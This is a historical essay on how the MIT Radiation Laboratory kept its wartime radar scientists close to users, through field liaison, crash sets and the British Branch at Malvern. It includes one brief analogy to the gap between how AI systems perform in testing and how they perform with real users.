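# The MIT Radiation Laboratory's Field Staff and British Branch at Malvern: Keeping Researchers Close to Users

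## What was the MIT Radiation Laboratory, and why did its radar need scientists in the field?

The Radiation Laboratory was a civilian laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It developed microwave radar for the American and British forces from November 1940 to December 1945. Its director, the physicist Lee DuBridge (1946), described it in *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* as the largest wartime laboratory in its field. Many of its scientists went to air bases, radar stations and battlefronts to install, repair and modify the sets they had designed. In autumn 1943 the laboratory opened a permanent British Branch at Great Malvern in England. AI safety researchers face a comparable problem, since an AI system may behave differently with real users than in a test.

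### How radar works

A radar transmitter sends out pulses of radio waves that may last only a millionth of a second. Between pulses it is silent for a few thousandths of a second, while a receiver in the same place picks up echoes from ships, aircraft or land. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, *c*, so an echo that returns after a time *t* comes from an object at a distance of *ct*/2, since the pulse travels out and back. The official American account of 1945, the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Radar*, gives the example of an object 1,000 yards away, whose echo arrives about six millionths of a second after the pulse. Wartime sets could time an echo closely enough to fix the range to within 5 or 10 yards.

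A radar finds a target's direction with its antenna, which concentrates the pulses into a beam much as a searchlight does. The echo is strongest when the beam points straight at the target, so the operator can read the target's bearing from the position of the antenna. If the antenna rotates, the set can plot all the echoes on a round screen as a map with the radar at its centre. The echoes appear as blobs of light that look nothing like ships or aircraft, so only a trained operator can interpret them.

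A radar can separate two neighbouring objects only if its beam is narrow. The width of the beam, in radians, is roughly λ/*D*, where λ is the wavelength and *D* the width of the antenna. Much of the radar in use at the start of the war worked at a wavelength of about 1.5 metres. By early 1942, according to the Bell Laboratories Record (1946), some aircraft sets worked at 9 centimetres with antennas of 30 inches (76 centimetres) or more. At that wavelength, a 30-inch antenna produces a beam about 7 degrees wide. To produce the same beam at 1.5 metres, the antenna would have to be nearly 13 metres across, which no night fighter could carry. But the 9-centimetre sets still weighed 400 pounds or more, too much for the aircraft that flew from carriers.

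Before the war, physicists in Britain, Germany and the United States understood the advantages of microwaves, radio waves only centimetres long, but had no adequate way to generate them. The best American device, a vacuum tube called the klystron, produced about one watt at 10 centimetres, far too little for a useful echo. In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot at the University of Birmingham invented the cavity magnetron, a tube that produced kilowatts at the same wavelength. A British mission under the scientist Henry Tizard took a magnetron to Washington that September, and engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories measured its output at about 15 kilowatts.

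The magnetron supplied enough power for microwave radar, but nearly everything else still had to be invented. No one could yet buy receivers, antennas, switches or displays for these wavelengths.

### The laboratory and its people

President Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) in June 1940 to bring civilian scientists into work on weapons. The committee placed contracts with universities and firms rather than running its own laboratories. Its microwave section, under Alfred Loomis, a lawyer who had turned to physics, wanted a site near both an airfield and the sea. Karl Compton, MIT's president and an NDRC member, recounted the search in *Index* (edited by Henney, 1953), the last volume of the laboratory's technical series. After the Army withdrew a hangar in Washington, Loomis and the NDRC's head, Vannevar Bush, asked Compton whether MIT could find 11,000 square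 feet immediately. MIT's vice-president confirmed within a few hours that it could.

The first contract was worth $455,000. In 1941 the NDRC became part of a larger agency under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which funded the laboratory for the rest of the war. MIT received $106.8 million in OSRD contracts, nearly all of it for radar. This was 23 per cent of the agency's research spending. The name "Radiation Laboratory" was deliberately misleading. It suggested nuclear physics, which people then thought too immature to affect the war, according to a short history by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a later MIT institution that adopted much of the wartime laboratory's way of working.

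DuBridge came from the University of Rochester. *Interview with Lee A. DuBridge* (DuBridge and Goodstein, 1982) recounts that he had been dean of the faculty there and had arranged for the university to build a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates atomic particles. Many of his first recruits also came from cyclotron laboratories. Compton's explanation was that cyclotrons and radars both work by pulsing large amounts of high-frequency power. Industry had also already hired many of the radio engineers for its own war work, and few of them knew microwaves anyway. The recruits understood the physics, but DuBridge recalled that most of them had never heard of detecting aircraft by radio. They knew still less about how a night-fighter crew or a gun battery operated.

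The laboratory began with three tasks: a radar for night fighters, a radar to aim anti-aircraft guns, and a long-range navigation system. The first experimental set picked up echoes from the Boston skyline in January 1941, and by March a version was flying in a bomber. On flights that month, the scientists found that the equipment was very good at detecting ships and surfaced submarines, a use nobody had prioritized. DuBridge later judged the night-fighter project less important in the war than the many other radar sets that grew out of it.

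Accounts differ slightly on the laboratory's size at its founding and at its peak. DuBridge counted about 15 physicists at the founding meeting on 10 November 1940, while a memoir by the physicist Guyford Stever, published by the National Academies, gives about 20 by 1 December. The staff had passed 400 when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a year later, and peaked at 3,897 in August 1945. Of these, 1,189 were scientists and engineers, and 2,708 did technical, workshop, clerical and other supporting work. Lincoln Laboratory puts the peak at 3,500, but the higher figure agrees with DuBridge's "just under 4,000".

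### From prototype to factory

Several organizations normally worked on a new radar before it reached the forces. The laboratory built a prototype and showed that it worked. An industrial firm then redesigned it to military standards so that it could be mass-produced and survive rough use. The Army or Navy placed a production order, and the factory set up a line. The first night-fighter set followed this route. The laboratory gave its model to Bell Telephone Laboratories in May 1941, six months after starting work, and Bell turned it into a production design. Yet the Joint Board records that none of the new microwave equipment reached operational use in 1941.

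This was not slow by the standards of the time. James Phinney Baxter, the official historian of the OSRD, wrote in *Scientists Against Time* (1946) that specialists generally assumed a new weapon took at least four years to go from first idea to quantity production. Training men to use it and teaching commanders what it was good for could each take longer still.

Redesign took time partly because a faithful copy of a prototype did not necessarily perform as the prototype had. One likely reason is that at wavelengths of a few centimetres, the shape of the metal is itself part of the circuit. A waveguide, for example, is a hollow metal pipe that carries microwaves from the transmitter to the antenna, and how well it does so depends on its exact dimensions. Some of a prototype's performance may also have come from the skill of the people who adjusted it every day, which could not be recorded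 in drawings.

Many of the manufacturers were also new to the work. A maker of car locks became the forces' source of waveguide parts, and a car company built precision antenna mounts. Laboratory staff had to teach such firms microwave technique, and often help them devise production methods, before the services could begin to buy. The Joint Board describes manufacturers making major design changes in the middle of a production run to incorporate lessons from the laboratories and the battlefields.

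### Crash sets

Commanders in the field wanted new equipment sooner than this route allowed. The laboratory responded with crash sets, radars that it built by hand in small numbers and sent to the forces before full testing or factory production.

The Army or Navy began the process by asking for a limited number of sets. Neither the services' research groups nor their purchasing agencies could supply a small batch quickly, so in November 1941 the NDRC set up a model shop, the Research Construction Company, to supply such batches. The shop's first large job came on 15 December, eight days after Pearl Harbor. Officers of the Coast Artillery and the Signal Corps, which handled the Army's radio equipment, asked for 50 radars for harbour defence. They wanted sets similar to a laboratory prototype then running experimentally at the entrance to Boston harbour.

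Once the sets were ready, the laboratory shipped them without the systematic tests that a production model would have undergone. It skipped these tests deliberately to save the commander time. As a result, faults that testing might have exposed in Massachusetts instead appeared at an airfield or a gun site, where a unit was depending on the equipment.

The people who had built a crash set were often the only ones who knew how to install it properly and could work out how to use it. The forces had had little chance to train mechanics on such a new design, so the builders went with the equipment. In October 1943, for instance, two of them travelled to England with the first twelve bombers to carry H2X, an airborne radar that showed the ground through cloud.

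Between 1943 and 1945 crash procurement delivered over $30 million of equipment to the Army and Navy. This was 22 per cent of everything that the NDRC's radar division allocated, a large share for a research organisation to spend on manufacture. The Joint Board puts all radar deliveries to the two services by July 1945 at about $2.7 billion, so crash sets made up little more than 1 per cent by value. They arrived months before the factory versions, but this was useful only if somebody could keep them working.

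### DuBridge's estimate of 3,000 people

Work of this kind needed far more staff than the laboratory had when the United States entered the war. According to the biographical article *Lee A. DuBridge*, it had roughly 500 employees in early 1942. DuBridge estimated that it would need about 3,000 to cover engineering, small-scale production, installation in the field and training as well as research, and it had passed that figure by the end of the war. In March 1942 the laboratory reorganised into divisions. Some developed components such as magnetrons and antennas, while others built complete systems for aircraft, ships or ground stations and were responsible for keeping in touch with the forces' tactical problems.

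In his contribution to Henney's volume, DuBridge wrote that research in the true sense had been only a small, though vital, part of the laboratory's activity. He listed eleven functions, several of which could not be carried out from Cambridge alone. Staff tested new equipment, often under battle conditions. They helped the services bring it into use, modified it when needs changed, and helped train the people who would operate and maintain it. They also reported field experience and problems back to the laboratory "for guidance in future design". Design and research took up most of the effort in the early days, but the other functions took up a larger share as more sets reached the forces.

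Field engineers who told Cambridge why a radar had failed could improve every later set of that type, as well as helping the unit whose set they repaired. DuBridge had led the laboratory and was writing after the war. His list shows what the laboratory set out to do, but not how often a report from the field changed a design.

### Officers at the laboratory

Users also came to the scientists. The Army and Navy both kept permanent liaison offices at the laboratory, and the Navy's eventually grew to about thirty officers. By early 1945, an average of fifty officers a day were visiting for discussions and conferences. Each service also provided a flying unit to test airborne sets, and by the end of the war the two units had 95 aircraft between them.

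Baxter contrasted this with the German system, in which industrial scientists received specifications to meet but had no regular contact with the officers who would use what they built. A representative of a large German electrical firm testified that the authorities had let only one of its engineers see the firm's best radar in operation. Baxter was the official historian of the American effort and had reason to think well of it, but this complaint came from the German side.

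The laboratory's policy, DuBridge wrote, was to follow the course of the war and try to foresee what the forces would need, rather than wait for its visitors to tell it what to build. The laboratory then often had to do strenuous "selling" to convince a service that it needed a new radar, or that such a radar was possible. Compton described a similar exercise by a radar committee of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, on which both he and DuBridge sat. The members imagined an American force landing in North Africa, crossing the Mediterranean and fighting its way up through Italy. At each stage they asked whether radar would help, whether some other method would do better, and whether a suitable set already existed or would have to be developed. Compton dated the exercise to early 1943 and added that the members knew nothing of any such plan. He must have misremembered something, because Allied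 troops had landed in North Africa in November 1942.

Because development took so long, it was attractive to design equipment before anyone requested it, but the laboratory then had to guess how people would use it. Visiting officers could correct some of those guesses in Cambridge. Others proved wrong only when crews took the sets on operations, often thousands of miles from the designers.

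## How did the laboratory keep in touch with users before the British Branch?

Until autumn 1943 the laboratory had no permanent group in Britain. It relied on individual scientists who went out for a few weeks or months. Some traded information with the British in London. Others travelled with new equipment to airfields in the United States and to navigation stations on the coasts of Canada and Greenland.

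### The radar liaison men in London

OSRD's London Mission opened early in 1941 to exchange scientific information with British laboratories. Britain had a matching arrangement, and in April 1941 a minister told Parliament that a comprehensive scheme of scientific cooperation with the United States was already in operation (Hansard, 1941).

Kenneth Bainbridge, a physicist from the laboratory, reached London in March 1941 to study British radar, less than three weeks after the Mission opened. Frank Lewis took over the radar work in May 1941, and David Langmuir in September 1942. Guyford Stever joined Langmuir in January 1943. Stever's *In War and Peace* (2002) gives the fullest account of what a liaison officer did.

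DuBridge telephoned Stever one Saturday evening in autumn 1942 to offer him the post. Stever had finished his doctorate only the year before and was working on components for 1-centimetre radar. He prepared for two months, briefed first by the heads of the laboratory's divisions and then by staff at industrial and military laboratories, so he arrived knowing what the Americans could offer in exchange. The journey took 19 days instead of the expected three to five, partly because the authorities borrowed his flying boat to support the Casablanca conference between Roosevelt and Churchill.

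Langmuir and Stever were the radar office's only staff. They dealt with the Royal Navy, the British Army and the Royal Air Force (RAF), which each had their own radar laboratories. To get security clearance, they were introduced by senior Americans to senior British officials, who introduced them to the people below. After that they could talk to anyone at any level. Stever took notes at the committee that coordinated British work on vacuum tubes and visited the firms that made them. He also spent much of his time on the train between London and Great Malvern, where TRE, Britain's main air radar laboratory, and the British Army's radar establishment were based. TRE and the Radiation Laboratory had divided the work, with TRE concentrating on 10-centimetre radar and the Radiation Laboratory on components for 3-centimetre radar, so each needed to know about the other's progress.

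In spring 1943 Langmuir decided to compile a pocket book for the members of the Compton Mission, a visiting American delegation on radar policy. It listed every British radar in research, development or production, with its performance, timetable and intended use. The British had never made such a list because they feared it would reach the enemy. Stever soon left the notebook in a taxi outside the Air Ministry. He ran to Whitehall and stopped the only taxi in sight, which was the one he had taken.

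He used his own copy in September 1943, when he went back to Cambridge and gave a talk to the laboratory's staff. One of his examples was a British radar at Appledore in Devon that measured the height of aircraft. RAF fighter pilots on sweeps over the Continent needed to know the enemy's height to get above and behind him. The tracking radar the laboratory was then developing gave an aircraft's position very well but not its height. According to Stever, the laboratory added height finding after his talk.

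### The tapped rectifiers

Jerrold Zacharias, a physicist at the laboratory, had asked Stever to find out in England why the British manufacturer of crystal rectifiers got a much higher proportion of usable ones than the American manufacturer did, although the two countries had exchanged information about the process. A crystal rectifier was a small piece of silicon with the point of a fine tungsten wire resting on it. Microwave receivers used it in the mixer, the stage that converts an echo to a lower frequency that ordinary amplifiers can handle.

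Stever visited the manufacturer, the British General Electric Company, compared each step of the assembly line with Zacharias's description of the American process, and found them identical. Then he noticed that the women who packed the rectifiers gently tapped each one on the wooden table. When he asked why, they told him they got a better yield "if we tap it just so". The tap set the tungsten point firmly on the silicon. Stever reported this to Zacharias and regarded the problem as solved.

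Whoever described the process probably did not think of the tap as a step, because it happened during packing, after the rectifier was complete. Nobody had hidden it, but an American engineer who read the description had no reason to ask about it, because nothing in the text suggested a gap. Scholars use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that people exercise without writing them down, often because the skills are hard to put into words. The tap was easy to describe, and the packers explained it as soon as somebody asked. But the person asking had to be in the room, and had to know the American process well enough to recognise that the tap was not part of it.

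Stever told this story from memory nearly sixty years later, and he gave no yields for either factory before or after, so the size of the improvement in American production is unknown. The story is still good evidence that a careful exchange of documents can miss an important step.

### Radar for submarine hunters, 1942

Early in 1942 German submarines were sinking ships off the American east coast. The laboratory had a working microwave radar, known as ASV (air to surface vessel), that aircraft could use to find surfaced submarines, but its scientists could not interest the forces in using it immediately. The scientists were "frankly disgruntled", according to the official history of the Army group that eventually received the sets (online at the U-boat Archive).

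In February the Army ordered ten crews to collect modified B-18 bombers in Texas and fly them to Boston, where the laboratory would install the radar and teach the crews to use it. The demonstrations impressed one of the pilots, Lieutenant Colonel W. C. Dolan, but he doubted that they proved the radar would work in the field. At supper on 12 April he heard that a Navy observation plane was lost some fifty miles out to sea. He took off after one in the morning with a member of the laboratory's staff aboard, since his crew could not yet work the set well. At about three o'clock the radar showed something twenty miles away. The men saw nothing when they reached the spot, until a star shell rose and showed that they had found the missing plane. A destroyer rescued its crew.

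The Army had intended to send each B-18 back to its old station. Dolan proposed keeping all ten at one base, where specialists could service the radars, and lending them out as needed. The Army Air Forces agreed, chose Langley Field in Virginia, and in June 1942 created the 1st Sea Search Attack Group. Its job was to work out tactics for new anti-submarine equipment and to hunt submarines. Scientists from MIT, Columbia University and Bell Laboratories constantly worked within the group and flew in its aircraft.

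Another chapter of the history, also in the U-boat Archive, describes the results of this contact. The laboratory had made its sets by hand to no standard pattern. Only experienced mechanics could maintain them, but with such mechanics they performed about as well as later types. The first factory-built sets were more rugged but heavier, had a shorter range, and were less reliable than expected. Tests on them showed that a radar failed much more often in its first 50 hours of operation than afterwards. The Army Air Forces then required every unit taking radar overseas to put it through a "shake down" period first.

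The group's mechanics also listed the spare parts and test equipment they needed to keep the sets running, and the Army Air Forces based its standard tables on these lists. Users of the next factory model found errors of up to 25 per cent in measured range and settings that drifted in flight. A later model corrected both problems. The group also built a junction box that let the radar in a B-17 scan behind the aircraft as well as ahead, and the box became a standard modification for sets with the same kind of turret mounting.

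Some complaints had less effect. The group asked for a cure for water leaks above the indicator in the B-24, but the leaks continued, though most sets received waterproof covers. The group could also be blunt about the laboratory's own work. In June and July 1943 it tested a lightweight ASV radar from Cambridge and found it very reliable but unsuitable for hunting submarines, because its range was only half that of the factory model already in use.

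For the ASV project as a whole, the history records 504 hours of civilian labour and 182 hours of military labour on installation, plus 77½ hours of civilian instruction. The figures do not separate the laboratory's staff from other civilians, but installing early radar seems to have been mainly work for outsiders, even in a unit with good mechanics. The group was also unusually well placed to get faults corrected, because it existed partly to test equipment and at first reported directly to Army Air Forces headquarters, a channel that a scientist visiting an ordinary squadron would have lacked.

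### Loran stations in Canada and Greenland

The laboratory also sent people to build a navigation system. Loran, short for "long range navigation", used pulses at much lower frequencies than microwave radar and did not depend on echoes. The laboratory developed it for the Navy's convoy operations and to guide aircraft in all weather, according to the Radiation Laboratory's *Loran*.

Two stations on the coast, hundreds of miles apart, send out pulses in a fixed rhythm. A navigator measures the difference Δ*t* between the arrival times of the two pulses, after allowing for any delay built into the transmissions. The ship is farther from one station than from the other by a distance *c*Δ*t*, where *c* is the speed of radio waves, about 300 metres per millionth of a second. This places the ship somewhere on a curve called a hyperbola. A second pair of stations gives a second curve, and the ship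 is where the two cross. If the stations drift out of step by ten millionths of a second, the measured difference in distance is wrong by 3 kilometres, so somebody had to set up and check the timing at each new site with great care.

The first permanent pair of Loran stations, in New York State and Delaware, was on the air by June 1942, according to jproc.ca's *Loran A*. Builders broke ground at Baccaro, Nova Scotia, on 19 June, and the station began transmitting in September, according to the website Loran History. The scientists moved a large crew into a quiet hotel near the southern tip of the province, where they received signals from a hut a few miles away. Experts were so scarce that one newcomer became an "expert" almost overnight, learned to make the final measurements, and went off to a station near Canso, at the other end of Nova Scotia, but was then recalled to Cambridge for more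 training.

The Navy wanted a chain of seven stations across the North Atlantic, as Parrott (1944) recorded for the US Coast Guard in *The CG at War Vol I*. One was at Frederiksdal, near the southern tip of Greenland. A party surveyed the site in August 1942, and the laboratory and its contractors built the station between November and the following March. According to Loran History's *Loran Station Frederiksdal*, the station made its first test transmissions on 11 March 1943 but did not enter operational service until 15 January 1944. This gap may be why jproc.ca places the Greenland station in late 1943.

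The laboratory did not have to run these stations for long. Canadian naval personnel operated the transmitters in Nova Scotia, and the Coast Guard took over those in Newfoundland, Labrador and Greenland. Temporary postings suited this kind of job because most of the scientists could leave once the transmitters kept time and the crews knew their work.

### The trial of ground-controlled landing

In 1943 Luis Alvarez, a physicist at the laboratory, was working on a way to land aircraft in bad weather. A controller on the ground watched the approaching aircraft on a 3-centimetre radar and told the pilot by radio how to correct course and descent. Alvarez had first called the method ground-controlled landing, but pilots would not accept that a completely blind landing could be safe, so the name became ground-controlled approach.

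The laboratory sent its first landing system to Britain for trial in 1943. That July, Stever arranged for Alvarez to meet Air Commodore Donald Bennett, who commanded the RAF's Pathfinder Force, which marked targets for the main body of bombers. Alvarez arrived late and dishevelled, having crash-landed on the way. Bennett had just tried the landing system himself. Stever recalled that this test took place in Scotland, while other accounts put the British trial in England. He may well be wrong about the place, since he was repeating from memory what Bennett had said many years earlier.

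Bennett invited both men to stay the night. The RAF was about to bomb Hamburg and use Window for the first time, dropping bundles of aluminium foil strips to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. At the briefing the airmen argued loudly against it because they already had more than enough to do. They had changed their minds by the debriefing before dawn, when they knew that their airfield had lost no aircraft. A scientist who saw only the loss figures would have learned that Window worked, but not that its users had nearly balked at the extra work.

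### How TRE worked with the forces

Stever thought the American radar programme had nothing like the close connection between British laboratories and the forces. British scientists dealt every day with front-line airfields, naval ports and army units, and some took part in operations. The American group at Langley Field worked this way too, but it was one unit, a short flight from the laboratory, whereas in Britain this was the normal practice of a large establishment. TRE had about 200 people when it moved to the Dorset coast in May 1940 and about 2,000 when it moved to Malvern two years later, according to Penley in *TRE History*.

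Whitehead, a TRE scientist, described in *Memoirs of a Boffin* how quickly TRE could put equipment into use. To find their way back to base, fighter and patrol aircraft needed a radio beacon that their radars could recognise. Whitehead received an order for about 125, as soon as possible. He built the first in 48 hours from parts scrounged from another production line, and a newly recruited team of young women assembled the rest in an empty factory in Manchester. The batch was ready within 30 days of his arrival. Two 19-year-old TRE technicians, who had meanwhile made the antennas, then each drove a station wagon round the country, installing the beacons at RAF stations. The beacons stayed in service for two and a half years.

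The practice visitors remembered best was the "Sunday Soviet". A. P. Rowe, TRE's superintendent, began these meetings in 1940. On Sundays he invited senior officers, and sometimes ministers, to talk informally with his scientists about the problems of the war. They first met in Swanage. Llewellyn writes in *A.P.Rowe and his 'Sunday Soviets'* that they used the Grosvenor Hotel, but Whitehead remembered meeting in Rowe's office. After 1942 they met at Malvern. Commanders spoke openly about their plans, and even the most junior scientists could make suggestions. If the senior people liked an idea, they authorised work on it there and then. Whitehead recalled that one operation, against German hit-and-run bombers, had been over for weeks before anybody produced any paperwork for it, including the formal authorisation.

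Whitehead believed that the meetings probably influenced the outcome of the war more than any other single activity. Purbeck Radar's *Jimmy Rowe* credits them directly with Gee, Oboe and H2S, three systems for navigation and bombing. Both accounts come from admirers of TRE, and the meetings involved so little paperwork that these claims are hard to check. The accounts do agree that a scientist could hear about a problem from the commander who had it, without waiting for officials to turn it into a written requirement.

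*White Lecture Brisbane, 1943* gives a reason why written requirements worked badly. White, a visitor with less of a stake in TRE's reputation, was reporting to the Allied headquarters in Brisbane after an official tour of Europe and America. He argued that officers busy with operations were out of touch with the newest advances and so could hardly specify what they needed. The British had found that the only remedy was a "very close and intimate relation" between the services and senior scientists, with suggestions coming from both sides.

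The laboratory also had to stay in continuous contact with users because the enemy adapted. White described how the RAF's anti-submarine aircraft sighted fewer and fewer submarines after their radar had been in use for some time. Operational researchers, who studied the results of missions statistically, traced the decline to receivers that detected the radar in time for the submarines to dive. Radar with a shorter wavelength evaded these receivers until the Germans recovered similar equipment from aircraft lost over Germany. They then began to throw out buoys that looked just like surfaced submarines on the new radar. If a scientist had visited an airfield between any two of these changes, his account of it would soon have been out of date.

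British scientists had the advantage of working close to the war. When White turned to the Pacific, he found that both British and American laboratories had ideas about warning radar and fighter control there that bore little relation to the facts. TRE's habit of consulting users was evidently of limited help when those users were on the other side of the world. The Radiation Laboratory had a similar problem with the war in Europe, because an ocean separated it from the airfields.

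### What single visitors could not do

The American air force in Britain grew quickly during 1943 and badly wanted a radar that could find targets through cloud, so more of the laboratory's people came over to help. DuBridge and a colleague, Louis Turner, stayed on after the Compton Mission left, and what Stever called a "flood" of other visitors followed them. Each one needed help finding the right British counterpart, which added to the workload of a two-man office.

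A visit was still enough to answer some questions. DuBridge wanted to know why the British were persisting with 10-centimetre bombing radar when 3 centimetres gave a sharper picture. He learned that they knew this but had already committed much of their limited capacity to 10 centimetres, under heavy pressure from the RAF's bomber and anti-submarine commands. A visitor could get this kind of answer through conversations and report it home by letter, as had happened with the discovery of the tapped rectifiers.

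Keeping a bomber group's radar working took more than liaison. Handmade sets broke down from one mission to the next, and the people repairing them needed spare parts, test equipment and a workshop nearby. Dolan had gathered ten aircraft at one base so that a few specialists could look after them, but the American bombers in England flew from many airfields. A liaison officer could report a fault to Cambridge but had no staff to fix it. If the repair needed an expert from the laboratory, the journey might take days or, as Stever had found, nearly three weeks. Visitors who went home also took with them the contacts and experience they had built up in Britain, unless a successor had time to learn from them first. Stever thought the laboratory needed a group in Britain that could install, test, maintain and modify its radars.

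## How was the British Branch at Malvern set up, and who directed it?

The British Branch grew out of a visit to England by American radar planners in spring 1943. Both countries were developing radar for a growing range of military uses, but they had not coordinated their priorities or production goals. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had set up a committee on radar research and development under Karl Compton, and Britain had a similar committee under Sir Stafford Cripps, the minister of aircraft production. In April Compton went to England with what became known as the Compton Mission. Stever recalled that an admiral, an air force general and industrialists took part, in the IEEE History Center interview *H. Guyford Stever* (1993).

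The mission recommended closer technical cooperation and a clearer division of labour. The war with Japan would probably outlast the war in Europe, so the Americans were to concentrate on longer-term development. According to Stever, this meant magnetrons with more power, lower voltages and adjustable frequencies, as well as radar at 3 centimetres and 1 centimetre. The mission also recommended that the Americans open a radar laboratory at Great Malvern, along with a group for countermeasures (jamming and deceiving enemy radar). Both would work closely with TRE but remain independent of it.

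A group in England could look after the radar sets already in action so that the laboratory's staff in Cambridge, Massachusetts, could spend more of their time on radar for a later stage of the war.

### The founding terms

Guerlac's *Radar in World War II* gives the fullest account of how the branch began. As the laboratory's own historian, he had a close view of events but also some reason to present them favorably.

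In August 1943 Louis Turner, who had stayed in Britain after the mission, told Stever that he had the job of discussing a British branch, and Stever helped brief him on whom to see. Turner then held preliminary talks with Rowe, TRE's superintendent, and other British officials. They agreed that the branch's director would have complete local authority over the American staff, and that the needs of US forces in Europe would come first. The radar group and the countermeasures group would have separate administrations.

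On 9 September DuBridge asked OSRD to approve the branch as a regular division of the laboratory, with a director who reported directly to him. Its purpose was "a more extensive and effective use of radar in the European war", and its staff would work with British scientists and with the forces of both countries. The NDRC approved the request on 1 October, eleven days after the first director, Lauriston Marshall, arrived in England.

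Ten days after the approval, a conference in Compton's office at MIT worked out the finances. The MIT Corporation, the institute's governing body, authorised spending in Britain under the laboratory's existing contract, so OSRD did not have to negotiate a new one. Doug Ewing, an assistant to DuBridge, coordinated preparations on the American side, and the London Mission lent Stever to the laboratory that autumn to help.

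These terms gave the director unusual freedom. He could move an engineer from one airfield to another without asking Cambridge. But his staff still belonged to the laboratory, and he reported to its head, DuBridge. If the branch needed a part, a specialist or a design change, he could ask DuBridge directly, whereas a separate agency would have had to apply from outside.

### Why the laboratory wanted a permanent group

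The laboratory's visitors had already found that the handmade sets needed repairers close by. Secrecy was another reason to have scientists in Britain. The forces classified information about enemy radar and jamming very highly, so it was hard to send across the Atlantic through several offices. Scientists in Britain could discuss it directly with the operational groups, often before anybody had written a report, and could then start work quickly on urgent problems.

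Baxter describes how badly the official channels had worked in America. In 1942 the scientists developing countermeasures in Cambridge could draw on the Radiation Laboratory's knowledge, but secrecy rules kept them from passing anything back. Radar designers therefore learned practically nothing about jamming and gave little or no thought to how easily an enemy could jam their sets, at a time when the British feared a large German jamming programme. The NDRC's new countermeasures division needed almost a year to arrange a workable exchange of intelligence with the Army and Navy. The laboratory then assigned staff member James Lawson to review its microwave designs and make them harder to jam.

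Better channels may therefore have been in place by the time the branch opened, but reports were still delayed because somebody had to write them, get permission to release them and send them overseas. An engineer who could act on what he heard in a conversation at an airfield avoided these steps.

Louis Ridenour, a physicist on the laboratory's steering committee, later observed that "all of us technical people" had tended "to overemphasize the importance of gadgetry" and to ignore "its operational use". An engineer who watched a crew at work could tell whether a poor result came from a fault in the radar or from the way the crew had learned to use it, which a written complaint that the set "did not work" might leave unclear.

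Two of OSRD's vehicles illustrate Ridenour's point better than any radar. One was an amphibious jeep. Baxter records that the Army gave its drivers no special training, and that some did not know they had to fit plugs in the hull before entering the water. Others tried to drive through heavy surf, which it was not designed to handle. The Army stopped production after 13,000 were built.

The DUKW, a much larger amphibious truck, was a better machine but still ran into trouble when untrained soldiers drove it. In December 1942 specially trained soldiers demonstrated it on Cape Cod for ten days without a mishap, which convinced onlookers that troops with very little training could operate it in any conditions. The War Department sent a hundred DUKWs to four theatres of war without trained drivers, and the units that received them at first declared them unseaworthy. OSRD staff had to travel overseas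 to show that the vehicle worked.

### The countermeasures laboratory next door

The second American group at Malvern was the American British Laboratory of Division 15, or ABL-15. Division 15 was the NDRC's countermeasures division. Countermeasures work had begun inside the Radiation Laboratory, but in 1942 OSRD moved it to a new Radio Research Laboratory at Harvard, partly for security and partly because people thought a group with a different aim needed its own premises and spirit. The American groups at Malvern were divided along the same lines.

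Jamming works because a radar's echo is so weak. A radar's pulse spreads out as it travels, so its intensity at an aircraft a distance *R* away is proportional to 1/*R*². The aircraft reflects a small part of the pulse, which spreads out again on the way back, so the echo that reaches the radar is proportional to 1/*R*⁴. A signal from a jammer on the aircraft travels only one way, so it falls off as 1/*R*². When the distance doubles, the echo drops to a sixteenth of its strength but the jamming drops only to a quarter. At long range, even a small transmitter can hide the echo in noise.

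A jammer has to transmit on the radar's frequency, so whoever tunes it must know what frequency the enemy is using. Most of the German radars that Allied jammers had to defeat worked between 550 and 570 megahertz. The Radio Research Laboratory designed an airborne jammer called Carpet for the radars that aimed anti-aircraft guns. In summer 1943 the Americans flew two hundred Carpets to England, and 68 aircraft used them on a raid over Bremen that October. Baxter reports that these aircraft suffered much lighter losses than those without Carpet, though he gives no figures. The Germans responded by trying to shift their frequencies. One type of early-warning radar at first occupied a band about 8 megahertz wide and eventually spread over about 100 megahertz. Information about enemy frequencies went out of date quickly, which was a strong argument for doing some of the work in England.

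In autumn 1942, the Harvard laboratory had attached two staff members to British research laboratories at Britain's request. During Compton's visit, Air Commodore Addison of the RAF proposed a full laboratory instead. OSRD gave Harvard a contract to run it. Its main task was to help the US Eighth Air Force, which bombed Germany from bases in England, bring new countermeasures into combat. It also collected information for the division's contractors at home.

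ABL-15 began with about thirty people, working across the road from TRE under Victor Fraenckel of the General Electric Company. When Fraenckel left to advise the American air commander Carl Spaatz, John Dyer of the broadcaster CBS replaced him as director. The staff eventually reached 68. Division 15 spent about $1 million on ABL-15, about 4 per cent of its spending on radar countermeasures, compared with $15 million on the Harvard laboratory.

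Baxter called the venture a "huge success" and cited an estimate that countermeasures saved the American strategic air force in England 450 aircraft and 4,500 casualties. That estimate covers every countermeasure the force used, including equipment designed and built in America, so it cannot show how much ABL-15 contributed.

### Staff and premises at Malvern

TRE had taken over Malvern College, a boys' boarding school. The British Branch first worked in temporary quarters in TRE's main building and in a brick hut that Canadian radar workers had used. It later moved into six new brick huts with corrugated iron roofs, on the slope below the school. The huts held laboratories, a machine shop, a stockroom and offices. Their total floor area was 7,300 square feet (680 square metres), about two-thirds of what Loomis and Bush had wanted in 1940 for the whole Radiation Laboratory. A wartime film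 in IWM's *Collection of Radar Films from Telecommunications Research Establishment, Malvern* shows the branch's laboratories and workshops.

The Americans crowded into rooms at the County Hotel, where their high spirits unsettled the elderly ladies who lived there.

The branch started with about 30 people, by Stever's account, and passed 100 after the Normandy landings of June 1944. In July 1944 it had 99. The laboratory supplied 78 of them, equal to 2 per cent of the laboratory's peak staff, and TRE provided 10 British employees. The branch's work continued after factory models replaced the crash sets, and manufacturers had sent the other 11 people to help the forces with factory-built equipment.

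The branch was organised like a small version of its parent, with four technical divisions. S. J. Simmons ran airborne radar, E. G. Schneider ground radar, J. Curry Street navigation and W. H. Jordan components. Baxter called the branch and ABL-15 "pools of personnel, equipment, shop, and know-how" rather than laboratories in the usual sense, because they mostly modified and debugged existing equipment and helped people use it. The staff also revised training manuals and worked with air force officers on tactics.

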